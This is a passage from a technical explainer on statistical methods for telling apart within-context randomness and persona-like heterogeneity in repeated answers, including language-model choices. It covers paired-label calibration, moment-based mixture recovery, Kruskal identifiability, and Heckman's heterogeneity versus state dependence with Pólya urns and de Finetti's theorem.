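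In *Reply* (2013), Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, argued that Birnbaum's two new tests had unknown rates of false alarms and that the results did not replicate in other data from the same participants. According to Birnbaum, they also argued that the true-and-error model implies independence, and that it would become untestable if people could change their true preferences between sessions. The model implies independence only if everyone has the same true preference all the time. If people truly prefer gamble B in 63% of sessions and the error rate is 11%, they choose B 60% of the time. Under independence they would choose it twice in 36% of sessions, but the model predicts 50%. The model also remains testable when true preferences change between sessions, because it cannot fit, for example, data in which 25% of pairs of answers switch in one direction and 5% in the other.

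Birnbaum is right on these two points, since both are matters of algebra. Whether individuals keep a preference for a whole session is an empirical question, and data from 18 people, analyzed with disputed tests, are not enough to answer it. The later model in *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2023) lets true preferences drift over time instead of treating them as fixed.

### Pairs of labels in machine learning

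Machine-learning researchers reached the same method by studying predictions like the 50% ones for X-ray scans. They call real ambiguity in a scan *aleatoric* uncertainty, and a program's inability to tell clear scans apart *epistemic* uncertainty. An image is like a respondent, and the labels people give it are like the respondent's answers. Differences between images that look alike to the program correspond to differences between personas, and disagreement over the label for one image corresponds to within-persona randomness.

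Johnson and colleagues proposed training a program on two independent labels for each input and giving it the first label when it predicts the second. They compare this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. An expert gains nothing by peeking, so any improvement from the first label measures what the program had not learned.

Their central theorem makes this exact. A program is calibrated in the ordinary sense if its predicted probabilities match the true averages over inputs that it treats alike. It is *second-order calibrated* if it also correctly reports how much the true probabilities vary among those inputs. The theorem states that a program calibrated at predicting pairs of responses is automatically second-order calibrated, and that every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated pair predictor. For a response $y$, the variance is

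$$\hat V(y) = \hat P(y)\,[\hat P(y \mid y) - \hat P(y)],$$

where $\hat P(y \mid y)$ is the predicted probability of $y$ after the program has seen one $y$. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 80% of the time, the other half 20%, and the program cannot distinguish them. It should predict heads with probability 0.5, and with probability 0.68 after seeing one head from the same coin. The formula gives $0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.09$, the variance in account M.

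If a program is calibrated, a small variance also guarantees that its report is close to the true probability for most inputs. For example, if it reports 50% with a variance of at most 0.0005, at least 95% of the coins that receive this report have a true probability of heads between 40% and 60%.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. Their best pair-trained network predicted an average variance of 0.054, summed over the ten classes, and its actual squared error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, whose disagreement is used as a measure of ignorance, predicted 0.014, but its actual squared error was 0.053. Both classified 94.9% of images correctly. On a harder version with scrambled images, the ensemble's error nearly tripled but its estimate stayed at 0.014, while the pair-trained network's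 estimate rose to 0.153, close to its actual error of 0.150.

The guarantee depends on calibration, which is harder to achieve with text. The researchers trained a small language model on statements about the digits of π. Its confidence score sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible in a calibrated model, and in rare cases reached about 10,000. An experimenter who only wants $\rho$ for a model's choices can avoid this risk by drawing pairs of answers and counting them, since the pair formulas do not require the model to predict anything about itself.

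Ahdritz and colleagues extended the idea from pairs to *k-snapshots*, sets of $k$ independent labels for one input. In their X-ray example, if two doctors label each scan, ambiguous scans produce all four combinations of labels equally often, while the doctors never disagree on clear scans. A program calibrated on k-snapshots gives good estimates of the first $k$ moments of the mixture, which are the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^k$. As $k$ grows, its predictions approach a full description of the mixture, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

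The number of labels a researcher needs therefore depends on how she measures uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues show that two are enough for Brier entropy, which for two options is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and so splits in the same way as the variance. Entropy in bits splits differently because it is not a function of $p$ and $p^2$ alone. Account M has 36% of its variance between contexts but only 0.28 of its one bit, and another mixture with the same mean and variance can have a different number of bits between contexts.

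They also point out that some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once and can't be sampled again. Language models are among the easier cases, because a program that learns from another model can request as many labels per input as it needs.

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, studied how accurately $n$ pairs can be used to check whether a program's reported variances are right. After adding a little random noise to the program's outputs, they could estimate the calibration error to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and they proved that no method can improve on $1/\sqrt{n}$. Without the noise or some other restriction, the worst-case inaccuracy may not shrink at all as data accumulate. This difficulty comes from checking a separate prediction for every input, so estimating a single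 overall $\rho$ for one prompt needs no such restriction.

Ciosek and colleagues also showed that pairs can repair a bad estimate. They deliberately undertrained an ensemble until its reported variance had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. Correcting the estimate with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74. They also used real votes from crowd workers on the sentiment of weather messages to test how well methods could find messages on which two new workers would disagree. Their method found 46.4 disagreements per 100 messages checked, compared with 30.9 for the best method that corrected only the average and 49.8 for a perfect ranking. However, the researchers built the scores so that methods using one score at a time could not succeed, so we can infer little about ordinary use from the size of the advantage.

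Another recent proposal aims to use only one label per input. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, calls a program *epistemically calibrated* if, among all inputs that receive the same predicted distribution of probabilities, the actual rate of each label matches the mean of that distribution. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which allows errors to cancel between inputs that share a mean but differ in spread, but it still checks only means. Suppose a program examines a bag of fair coins and reports that each is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Half of the tosses come up heads, matching the mean of its prediction, so the program passes. Tossing each coin twice would expose the mistake, because half of the coins would show one head and one tail, which is impossible for a two-headed or two-tailed coin.

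## Why does recovering the whole mixture take three or more answers?

Pairs of answers give the mean and variance of the mixing distribution. An experimenter may want the full distribution, which describes how many kinds of persona the money-or-gamble prompt brings up, how common each one is, and how strongly each leans towards the sure money. To recover it, she has to draw more than two choices from each saved piece of reasoning.

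### What n answers reveal

Suppose she draws $n$ answers from each context, and the answers are conditionally independent. In a context with choice probability $p$, the first $k$ answers are all A with probability $p^k$. Averaging over contexts gives

$$P(\text{first } k \text{ answers all A}) = E[p^k].$$

Statisticians call $E[p^k]$ the $k$th moment of the mixing distribution. Single answers give the first moment, which is the mean, and pairs of answers also give the second. With $n$ answers per context, a researcher can measure the first $n$ moments.

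The answers contain no other information about the mixture. The sequences AAB, ABA and BAA all have probability $p^2(1-p)$, so their order is uninformative and only the number of As, $K$, matters. Its distribution is

$$P(K=j)=\binom{n}{j}\,E[p^j(1-p)^{n-j}],$$

where $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of ways to place $j$ As among $n$ answers. Multiplying out the product leaves no power of $p$ higher than $n$. With three answers, for example, the chance of exactly two As is $3(E[p^2]-E[p^3])$. So if two mixing distributions share their first $n$ moments, they give the same distribution of $n$ answers, and collecting more contexts does not help. The limit on single answers is the case $n=1$.

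### Two mixtures that pairs cannot separate

In account M, half of the contexts have $p=0.2$ and half have $p=0.8$. Compare it with a new account:

- **Account S.** In 9/34 of contexts (about 26%) $p=1$, and in the other 25/34 $p=0.32$.

Account S has a stubborn persona that never gambles and a wavering one that takes the sure money about a third of the time. Its mean is $9/34 + (25/34)\times 0.32 = 0.5$ and its second moment is $9/34 + (25/34)\times 0.32^2 = 0.34$, the same as in account M. Both accounts therefore produce 34% AA, 32% mixed pairs and 34% BB, with an intraclass correlation of 0.36. Three answers per context give different results:

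| As in three answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account M | 26.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Account S | 23.1% | 32.6% | 15.4% | 28.9% |

The last column is the third moment, which is 0.26 in one account and about 0.289 in the other. The middle columns differ more, because in account S only the wavering persona gives mixed triples, and it leans towards B. About 150 triples are enough to tell the two accounts apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

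The accounts also make very different predictions about long conversations. If earlier choices have no effect on later ones, ten choices are all A in about 5% of contexts under account M and 26% under account S. We could not tell which figure to expect even from a million pairs.

Infinitely many other mixtures match the same pairs. A class is a group of contexts or people with the same choice probabilities. For any $a$ between 0 and 0.32, two classes with choice probabilities $a$ and $(0.34-0.5a)/(0.5-a)$ can be mixed to give a mean of 0.5 and a second moment of 0.34. The third moments of these mixtures run from 0.231 to 0.289, and every other mixture with the same first two moments has a third moment in that range.

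Pairs of answers determine the whole mixture only when the variance is at its minimum or maximum, as in accounts U and D.

### Recovering account M from three answers

Suppose the experimenter has measured the moments 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26 and assumes two classes. She can treat the two unknown choice probabilities as the roots of a quadratic equation, $t^2+bt+c=0$. Since every context's $p$ is one of the roots, $p^2+bp+c$ is zero in every context and so averages to zero. It still averages to zero after she multiplies it by $p$. This gives two equations:

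$$E[p^2]+b\,E[p]+c=0, \qquad E[p^3]+b\,E[p^2]+c\,E[p]=0.$$

With the measured moments, they become

$$0.34+0.5b+c=0, \qquad 0.26+0.34b+0.5c=0.$$

Subtracting half of the left equation from the right one removes $c$ and leaves $0.09+0.09b=0$. So $b=-1$ and $c=0.16$, and the quadratic is

$$t^2-t+0.16=0.$$

Its roots are $(1\pm\sqrt{1-0.64})/2$, or 0.2 and 0.8. If $w$ is the share of contexts with $p=0.8$, the mean is $0.8w+0.2(1-w)=0.5$, so $w=0.5$. She has recovered account M completely. With account S's third moment, the same steps give $t^2-1.32t+0.32=0$, whose roots are 1 and 0.32.

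The French engineer Gaspard de Prony published the method in 1795. *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains* (Rabani, Schulman and Swamy, 2012) uses a version of it for any number of classes. With $m$ classes, the equation has degree $m$, and the first $2m-1$ moments give the $m$ linear equations that determine its coefficients. The roots are the choice probabilities, and another set of linear equations gives the weights.

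### More classes, more answers

A mixture of $m$ classes has $m$ choice probabilities and $m-1$ free weights, because the weights sum to one, for a total of $2m-1$ unknowns. Each respondent's $n$ answers supply $n$ moments, so $2m-1$ answers per respondent should be enough, and a short argument confirms it.

Suppose two mixtures of at most $m$ classes share their first $2m-1$ moments. Together they contain at most $2m$ different values of $p$. For each of these values, there is a polynomial of degree at most $2m-1$ that equals 1 at that value and 0 at all the others. Its average under each mixture is the weight that the mixture gives to that value. This average depends only on the first $2m-1$ moments, so both mixtures give the value the same weight. Since this holds for every value, the two mixtures are identical.

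Vandermeulen and Scott prove that $2m-1$ answers always suffice to recover a mixture of $m$ classes, whether the answers are letters, numbers or whole paragraphs, and whatever probabilities the classes assign to them. The result requires answers from the same respondent to be independent given the respondent's class. It also rules out only rival mixtures with at most $m$ classes.

They also prove that $2m-2$ answers can fail for every $m$. For two classes, accounts M and S are an example. For three classes, these two mixtures share their first four moments (0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.144):

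- $p$ is 0, 0.4 or 0.8, with weights 1/16, 10/16 and 5/16.
- $p$ is 0.2, 0.6 or 1, with weights 5/16, 10/16 and 1/16.

Four answers per context cannot distinguish the two mixtures. With five answers, the chance that all five are A is 10.88% for one mixture and 11.12% for the other. The weights come from the row 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1 of Pascal's triangle, assigned alternately to the two mixtures. The odd-numbered rows give a similar pair for any number of classes.

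### Why a third measure makes the difference

Researchers can also combine answers to different questions, such as the money question and the road question. The questions can have more than two options. A table for each question gives the answer probabilities, with one row per class and one column per option. In account M the table for the money question has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).

Two answers per respondent produce a two-way table of joint probabilities. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the tables for the two questions and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of class weights, the joint table is

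$$P = M_1^{\mathsf T} D\, M_2 = (M_1^{\mathsf T} R)(R^{-1} D\, M_2)$$

for any invertible matrix $R$. Many choices of $R$ lead to another set of valid weights and answer probabilities, so the factorisation isn't unique, just as 12 is both $3\times 4$ and $2\times 6$. Accounts M and S are two factorisations of the same table, which has 34% in the AA and BB cells and 16% in each of the others.

With a third answer, the same classes have to explain two tables at once. Split account M's contexts by their third answer:

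$$T_A=\begin{pmatrix}0.26&0.08\\0.08&0.08\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_B=\begin{pmatrix}0.08&0.08\\0.08&0.26\end{pmatrix}.$$

$T_A$ gives the joint probabilities of the first two answers together with a third answer of A, and $T_B$ does the same for B. Each class contributes the same pattern to both tables, but in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$. If $\lambda$ equals that ratio for one class, that class cancels out of $T_A-\lambda T_B$, leaving only the other class. A two-way table from a single class has a determinant of zero. Setting the determinant to zero gives $\lambda^2-4.25\lambda+1=0$, so $\lambda$ is 4 or 0.25. These are the odds of A in the two classes, so the probabilities of choosing A are 0.8 and 0.2.

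The mathematician Joseph Kruskal found a general condition for three measures, which Allman and colleagues use as the basis of their results. The *Kruskal rank* of a table is the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others (the weights may be negative). If the tables for three questions have Kruskal ranks $I_1$, $I_2$ and $I_3$, there are $r$ classes, each with a positive weight, and

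$$I_1+I_2+I_3 \ge 2r+2,$$

then the joint distribution of the three answers determines every class weight and every answer probability, apart from the order in which the classes are listed.

A question with two options has a Kruskal rank of 2 if every class answers it with different probabilities and 1 if any two classes answer it alike. The ranks of three such questions sum to at most $2+2+2=6$, which is just enough for two classes. Three questions with three options each can reach 9, which is enough for three classes, since they require 8. But suppose that on every question one class always picks A, another always picks B, and the third picks each of them half the time and never picks C. The third class's row is then the average of the other two, so each question's rank falls to 2 and the sum falls to 6, which is too low for three classes.

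Offering more options can also reduce how many times a single question must be repeated. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows that if every set of $k$ classes has linearly independent answer probabilities, $n$ answers are enough to recover a mixture of $m$ classes whenever $(k-1)n \ge 2m-1$. With two options, $k$ is 2, so the requirement is again $2m-1$ answers. With four options, $k$ is 4 except in special cases where some four classes have linearly dependent answer probabilities, so eight classes usually need only five answers instead of fifteen.

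### Different questions or the same one

Allman and colleagues apply Kruskal's theorem to longer questionnaires by bundling questions together. A bundle of three two-option questions has eight possible answer patterns, which work like the options of a single question. With eight classes, seven two-option questions can be split into bundles of three, three and one. The two large bundles can each have a Kruskal rank of 8 and the single question a rank of 2, for a total of 18, which is exactly the $2\times 8+2$ the theorem requires. In general, $2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil+1$ different two-option questions are enough for $r$ classes, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

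| Classes | Answers to the same two-option question | Answers to different two-option questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 |

The numbers differ because answers to different questions are distinguishable. From seven answers to one question, the experimenter learns only how many were A, which gives seven independent numbers. Seven answers to different questions form one of 128 patterns, which gives 127 independent numbers. Using different questions also adds unknowns, since each class has a separate probability for every question, but eight classes and seven questions have only 63 unknowns in total.

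Data can supply more numbers than a mixture has unknowns and still fit more than one mixture. The statistician Leo Goodman studied a mixture of three classes answering four two-option questions, which has 14 unknowns, while the data supply 15 numbers. The distributions that such mixtures can produce have only 13 dimensions, so different mixtures must produce the same distribution. Three classes therefore need a fifth question. In other cases the formula may require more questions than necessary, and Allman and colleagues think their bound is unlikely to be the lowest possible.

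The figures for different questions hold only *generically*: identification may fail for some parameter values, but the probability of choosing such values at random is zero. Repeating the same question is one of the exceptions, because each class must then have the same answer probabilities each time. An experimenter with eight personas therefore cannot ask one question seven times and rely on the 7 in the table.

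The 7 also depends on the assumption that there are only eight classes. Without that assumption, one firm type for each of the 128 answer patterns would fit the data just as well, as is the case with any set of unrepeated questions.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems recover the classes but not their names. The data are the same whether the cautious persona is called "class 1" or "class 2". Statisticians call this freedom to renumber the classes *label swapping*. It is harmless when a researcher describes a single fitted mixture. But suppose she fits account M to two batches of contexts and averages the results by class number. If the software lists the personas in opposite orders, she gets 0.5 for both, so the personas look identical.

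When the questions differ, recovery can still fail at exceptional parameter values. Suppose the cautious and bold personas differ on the money question and on a question about insurance, but take the safe road equally often. The road question then has a Kruskal rank of 1, so the three ranks sum to 5 instead of the required 6. The other two questions form a two-way table, which has many factorisations. Exact ties may be rare, but if the personas answer the road question almost alike, it adds almost no information.

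The number of classes is a bigger assumption, and Allman and colleagues take it as known. Suppose 18% of contexts always produce A, 18% always produce B, and the other 64% choose at random with $p=0.5$. This mixture's first three moments are 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26, the same as account M's. An experimenter who has three answers per context and assumes two classes will infer a cautious persona and a bold one, although no context has a choice probability of 0.2 or 0.8.

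A fourth answer distinguishes the new mixture from account M, because their fourth moments are 0.22 and 0.2056. Four answers also rule out every other rival to account M, with any number of classes. The quantity $(p^2-p+0.16)^2$ cannot be negative, and its average depends only on the first four moments. Account M's moments make that average zero, which is possible only if $p$ is 0.2 or 0.8 in every context. For the three-class mixture, the average is 0.0144. More generally, Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher report that $2m$ answers are enough to distinguish an $m$-class mixture from every other mixture, whereas $2m-1$ answers are enough to distinguish it from every other mixture with $m$ or fewer classes.

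### Close classes and small samples

The moments so far have been exact, but moments estimated from real data contain sampling error, which the recovery can magnify greatly. In the worked example, $b$ was multiplied by the variance of $p$, so solving for $b$ divides any error in the moments by that variance. If the experimenter overestimates account M's third moment by 0.0005 but has the other two moments exactly right, the recovered choice probabilities move by only about 0.003. If the true classes are instead 0.45 and 0.55, each with half of the contexts, the variance is just 0.0025, and the same error turns them into 0.49 with 95% of the contexts and 0.71 with 5%. In a sample of 10,000 triples, the sampling error in the share of AAA is typically several times larger than 0.0005.

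*The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models* (2020) treats some dependence on the gap between classes as unavoidable, because two classes' separate weights have no meaning when the classes coincide. Fan and Li (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Sparse Moment Problems without Separation*, avoid this dependence by using a less demanding measure of error. This measure, *transportation distance*, is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one mixing distribution into another, so confusing two nearby classes or missing a very rare one adds little error. The badly recovered mixture of 0.49 and 0.71 is only about 0.055 away from the truth, while accounts U and D are 0.5 apart. Fan and Li's version of Prony's method needs no minimum gap between classes and still uses only $2m-1$ moments.

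Even by this forgiving measure, additional classes quickly become expensive. The pairs of mixtures built from Pascal's triangle show how fast. Each pair agrees on every moment but the last of the $2m-1$, and a researcher who uses the best possible test, with a 5% risk of error either way, needs roughly these samples to tell them apart:

| Classes | Answers per context | Contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 40 |
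| 3 | 5 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 7 | 60,000 |

Rabani and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even with ten or a hundred times $2m-1$ answers per respondent. The exponential growth stops when the number of answers per respondent rises faster than the number of classes. For classes about $1/m$ apart, on the order of $m^2\log m$ answers from each of about $m^3$ respondents are enough, because each respondent's share of As is then close to their true choice probability. Few people would answer the same question that many times, but an experimenter can easily draw hundreds of choices from one saved context.

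### Estimating the distribution without counting classes

Choice probabilities may vary smoothly from context to context, with no small set of persona classes. Fitting two or three classes would then be misleading. *Learning Arbitrary Statistical Mixtures of Discrete Distributions* (2015) and *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) both allow any mixing distribution, including a continuous one.

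The obvious method, a histogram of the share of As in each context, exaggerates the differences between contexts when there are few answers per context. Suppose account U is true and each context gives ten answers. Only about 25% of contexts will produce exactly five As, and 34% will produce at most three or at least seven. The histogram will look like a population of varied personas even though every context has $p=0.5$.

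Tian and colleagues use the moments instead. If a context gives $X$ As in $t$ answers, the share of sets of $k$ answers that contain only As is $\binom{X}{k}/\binom{t}{k}$. Averaging this share over contexts gives an unbiased estimate of the $k$th moment. They then lay a fine grid over the values of $p$ from 0 to 1 and look for the weights whose first $t$ moments best match the estimates.

With $t$ answers from each of enough respondents, the transportation distance between the estimate and the truth is at most about $\pi/t$. The histogram's error can be of order $1/\sqrt t$, which shrinks much more slowly as $t$ grows. No method can guarantee an average error below $1/(4t)$, however many respondents take part, because distributions that share $t$ moments can be that far apart. This lower bound is about 0.083 for three answers per respondent and 0.025 for ten.

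The guarantee can require a great many respondents. It includes a sampling term proportional to $3^t$ divided by the square root of the number of respondents, where $t$ is the number of answers each respondent gives. With ten answers, $3^t$ is 59,049, so the guarantee is of little use for samples of ordinary size.

The method does much better in practice than this worst case suggests. Tian and colleagues tested it on 25,156 airline flights, treating each flight number as a respondent and whether each departure was at least 15 minutes late as an answer. Each flight had at least 50 records, which gave a good approximation to the true distribution of lateness. The method came very close to that distribution using only six or ten departures per flight.

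They also applied the method to the sex of puppies, using records of about 8,000 litters from the Norwegian Kennel Club. If some parents were more likely than others to have males, the probability of a male would vary between litters. The first two moments of that probability were about 0.497 and 0.249, which imply a variance of roughly 0.002, where the maximum possible is 0.25. They concluded that the data were indistinguishable from a population in which every litter has a probability of one half, which is account U for puppies. Data on single births could not have established this.

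In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) study a different estimator for the same problem, which the psychologist Frederic Lord posed for test scores in the 1960s. Maximum likelihood picks the mixing distribution that makes the observed counts most probable, and it needs no tuning. Sampling error often produces shares that no mixing distribution could generate. With pairs from account U, for instance, the estimated variance is negative about half the time. Maximum likelihood replaces such shares with the closest ones that a mixing distribution could generate.

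Its error is of order $1/t$ as long as $t$ is small compared with $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of respondents. For larger $t$, up to a limit that also depends on $N$, the error is of order $1/\sqrt{t\log N}$. Vinayak and colleagues prove that no method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor. Because $N$ enters only through its logarithm, adding respondents helps much less than adding answers. Going from 10,000 contexts to a million raises $\log N$ by only half, so in the larger-$t$ range it reduces the error about as much as going from ten answers per context to fifteen.

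Maximum likelihood does not overcome the limit on moments either. Vinayak and colleagues point out that many mixing distributions can fit the observed counts equally well, so the smooth curve or set of spikes a program prints may be one of many. An experimenter with three answers per context could get account M, the 18–64–18 mixture or something in between, depending on where the program starts its search.

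All of these methods treat a respondent's answers as independent draws with a fixed $p$, an assumption that is easier to accept for puppies than for voters. Tian and colleagues also applied their method to 3,116 US counties, counting the winning party in each of the eight presidential elections from 1976 to 2004 as one answer. A county that voted Democratic in the first four elections and Republican in the last four has the same count as one that switched back and forth throughout, so the method treats both as having a constant, even chance of voting for either party.

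## Do repeated answers agree because of who answers or because of what was answered before?

When an experimenter asks a language model the money-or-gamble question twice in one conversation, the first answer is part of the context for the second. If the model chooses the sure money both times, its opening reasoning may favour that option, or the first choice may have made the same choice more likely the second time. Similarly, if a county voted Democratic four times and then Republican four times, its leaning may have changed partway, or each result may have made the same result more likely next time.

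Heckman uses *heterogeneity* for differences between respondents and *state dependence* for an effect of the earlier answer. He starts with records of accidents, jobs and unemployment, in which people who have experienced an event are more likely to experience it again. The pattern is true state dependence if the experience changes a person's preferences or circumstances, so that an otherwise identical person without it would behave differently later. It is spurious if the past event is only a sign of an unmeasured difference between people that persists over time.

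The distinction matters for policy. If losing a job makes later unemployment more likely, a short programme that keeps people in work during a recession will also lower unemployment years afterwards, as the economist Edmund Phelps argued in 1972. If instead some people are more prone to unemployment than others, the programme will have no lasting effect.

### Heckman's four urns

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Here the balls are marked A and B, and each respondent draws one ball per answer and puts it back.

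- **Identical urns.** Everyone's urn has the same contents, which never change. Past answers don't help to predict later ones.
- **Different urns.** The contents differ from person to person but never change. A first A suggests an urn rich in A balls, so another A is more likely.
- **Reinforced urns.** Everyone starts with the same contents, but drawing an A adds more A balls to the urn.
- **Drifting urns.** Everyone starts with the same contents. After each draw, whatever its result, a random handful of balls is swapped for balls from a large common stock. Recent answers predict the next one better than old answers do.

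Account U corresponds to identical urns, and accounts D and M to different urns. Only reinforced urns have true state dependence. The contents of drifting urns also change, but not because of the answers.

Heckman traces the problem to research on accident proneness by William Feller in 1943 and by Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman in 1951. Researchers had tried to solve it by counting how many people had no accidents, one accident, two accidents and so on. Bates and Neyman showed that researchers needed each person's accident history, in order.

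For example, suppose a reinforced urn starts with one A ball and one B ball and gains another A ball each time an A is drawn. Two draws give AA with probability 1/3, AB with 1/6, BA with 1/4 and BB with 1/4. A mixture of fixed urns can produce exactly the same distribution for the number of As, but it would make AB and BA equally likely, at 5/24 each. Detecting state dependence here therefore requires the order of the draws as well as the counts.

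### Differences that look like effects

Suppose account M is true and earlier answers have no effect. The chance of an A is then 0.68 after an A and 0.32 after a B. An analyst who overlooks the personas will conclude that choosing A raises the chance of another A by 0.36, which is also the intraclass correlation. The two figures agree in every pure mixture:

$$P(A\mid A)-P(A\mid B)=\frac{E[p^2]}{\mu}-\frac{\mu-E[p^2]}{1-\mu}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}=\rho.$$

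Heckman's study of married women's employment shows how large the mistake can be. He used three annual records for 198 white women aged 45 to 59, of whom 165 worked in either all three years or none. He fitted a model in which recent work could make further work more likely. The estimated effect fell from 1.46 to 0.136 when the model allowed for persistent unmeasured differences between the women. In his preferred version, it was 0.273, and whether that differs reliably from zero depends on the statistical test. For 332 women aged 30 to 44, he found no good evidence of any effect.

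The model that left out unmeasured differences between people also did badly on new data, predicting that about two of the 198 older women would work in all of the next three years, when 76 did. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) reports a milder case, also from employment records, in which leaving out permanent differences between people roughly doubled the estimated state dependence.

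State dependence can also be mistaken for lasting differences. *Robust tests for time-invariant individual heterogeneity versus dynamic state dependence* (Zincenko, Sosa-Escudero and Montes-Rojas, 2014) studies continuous outcomes such as economic growth. It shows that a standard test for lasting differences, which assumes no state dependence, also gives a positive result when state dependence is the only source of persistence. Likewise, the corresponding test for state dependence gives a positive result when lasting differences are the only source. The paper's modified tests remain reliable when there is a small amount of the other kind of persistence, but they are less sensitive than the standard tests when there is none.

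Heckman's estimates depend on an assumption he did not test, that past choices do not affect the unmeasured influences on later choices. He gives a possible exception, which is that women may invest more in their skills while they have a job. The survey did not measure that investment. If they do invest more, some of what his model treats as heterogeneity is a consequence of earlier work.

### A record that fits both explanations

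Even complete histories sometimes cannot separate heterogeneity from state dependence. The standard example is the Pólya urn, which starts with one A ball and one B ball. After each draw, the ball is returned along with another of the same kind.

The sequence AAB has probability $\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac14=\frac1{12}$. For ABA it is $\frac12\times\frac13\times\frac24$, which is also $\frac1{12}$, and BAA gives the same result. In general, the denominators for $n$ draws are $2, 3, \ldots, n+1$. The numerators for the As are $1, 2, \ldots, k$, wherever the As fall in the sequence, and those for the Bs are $1, 2, \ldots, n-k$. Any particular sequence with $k$ As therefore has probability

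$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

where $k!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $k$, and $0!$ is 1.

Now consider a pure mixture in which $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and earlier answers have no effect. To find the probability of a sequence, pick $n+1$ random numbers between 0 and 1. Let the first be $p$, and count each of the others as an A if it is below $p$. The first number is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$, so every number of As from 0 to $n$ has probability $1/(n+1)$. There are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ sequences with $k$ As, all equally likely, so each one has probability

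$$\frac{1}{n+1}\times\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{n!}=\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

Any sequence of answers, whatever its length, has the same probability under the urn as under the mixture. A researcher who only records answers therefore can't distinguish them, even with unlimited respondents and unlimited answers from each. Both give $\rho=1/3$, which reflects differences between respondents in the mixture and the effect of the first draw on the second in the urn, where all respondents start out identical.

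Heckman points out that the same problem affects any Pólya urn that adds the same number of balls whichever colour is drawn, because some mixture from the beta family of distributions always matches it. If the number depends on the colour, and nothing else changes the urns' contents, histories can reveal the state dependence, as AB and BA did for the urn that added balls only after an A.

### De Finetti's theorem

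Answers are *exchangeable* if the probability of a sequence depends only on how many As it contains and not on their order. In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti proved that if a process can continue forever and is exchangeable at every length, some pure mixture has exactly the same distribution. Under that mixture, every sequence with $k$ As in $n$ answers has probability $E[p^k(1-p)^{n-k}]$, where the expectation is over the mixing distribution of $p$. So if state dependence produces a process of this kind, recording more answers will never distinguish it from heterogeneity.

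The theorem is about probabilities and can't be used to determine why answers agree. In Pólya's urn, the share of As settles towards a limit as the draws continue, and across many urns these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Mathematically, an urn's limit plays the role of $p$, but it isn't fixed at the start and depends heavily on the early draws. A conversation could likewise develop a stable leaning because a few early choices happened to go one way.

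The requirement that the process can continue forever is necessary. If someone draws both balls without replacement from an urn with one A and one B, AB and BA are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But AA and BB never occur, and no mixture of fixed choice probabilities rules out both.

### When the record starts late

Researchers often begin recording in the middle of a process. The older women in Heckman's study had worked for about 11 years on average before his data began, so even their employment in the first recorded year could reflect earlier work. *Transition Probabilities and Moment Restrictions in Dynamic Fixed Effects Logit Models* (2023) describes the *initial conditions problem* as the difficulty of correctly specifying how the first recorded answers depend on respondents' unmeasured tendencies.

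Pólya's urn shows how unrecorded draws can mislead. After eight of them, the urn contains ten balls, and every number of A balls from one to nine is equally likely. A researcher who starts recording then will find people with very different urns and may conclude that they differed from the beginning. Heckman addressed this problem by predicting each woman's earlier experience from facts such as her education and family background. He said the method is exact only for testing whether state dependence exists, although simulations suggested that it also gave reasonable estimates of the size of the effect.

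### What the pattern of answers can rule out

In a pure mixture, the covariance between two answers equals $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, which cannot be negative, so mixed pairs can make up at most $2\mu(1-\mu)$ of the total, the share expected by chance. If mixed pairs exceed that share, either an earlier answer discourages repetition, as when Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 used their past choices to fill quotas, or respondents' tendencies themselves shift back and forth.

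A correlation of zero is less informative because heterogeneity and state dependence can cancel. Suppose half of the respondents have a 0.8 chance of choosing A the first time, the other half have a 0.2 chance, and everyone dislikes repeating an answer. Their chances of choosing A the second time are as follows:

| Respondents | After an A | After a B |
|---|---|---|
| Lean towards A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
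| Lean towards B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each of the four possible pairs then occurs 25% of the time, as in account U, even though respondents differ and each respondent's first answer affects their second.

Longer sequences allow a broader check, because a pure mixture makes all orderings of the same answers equally likely. Researchers who assume no state dependence can therefore compare sequences with the same number of As. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models allowing for state dependence* describes this as the obvious approach in that case.

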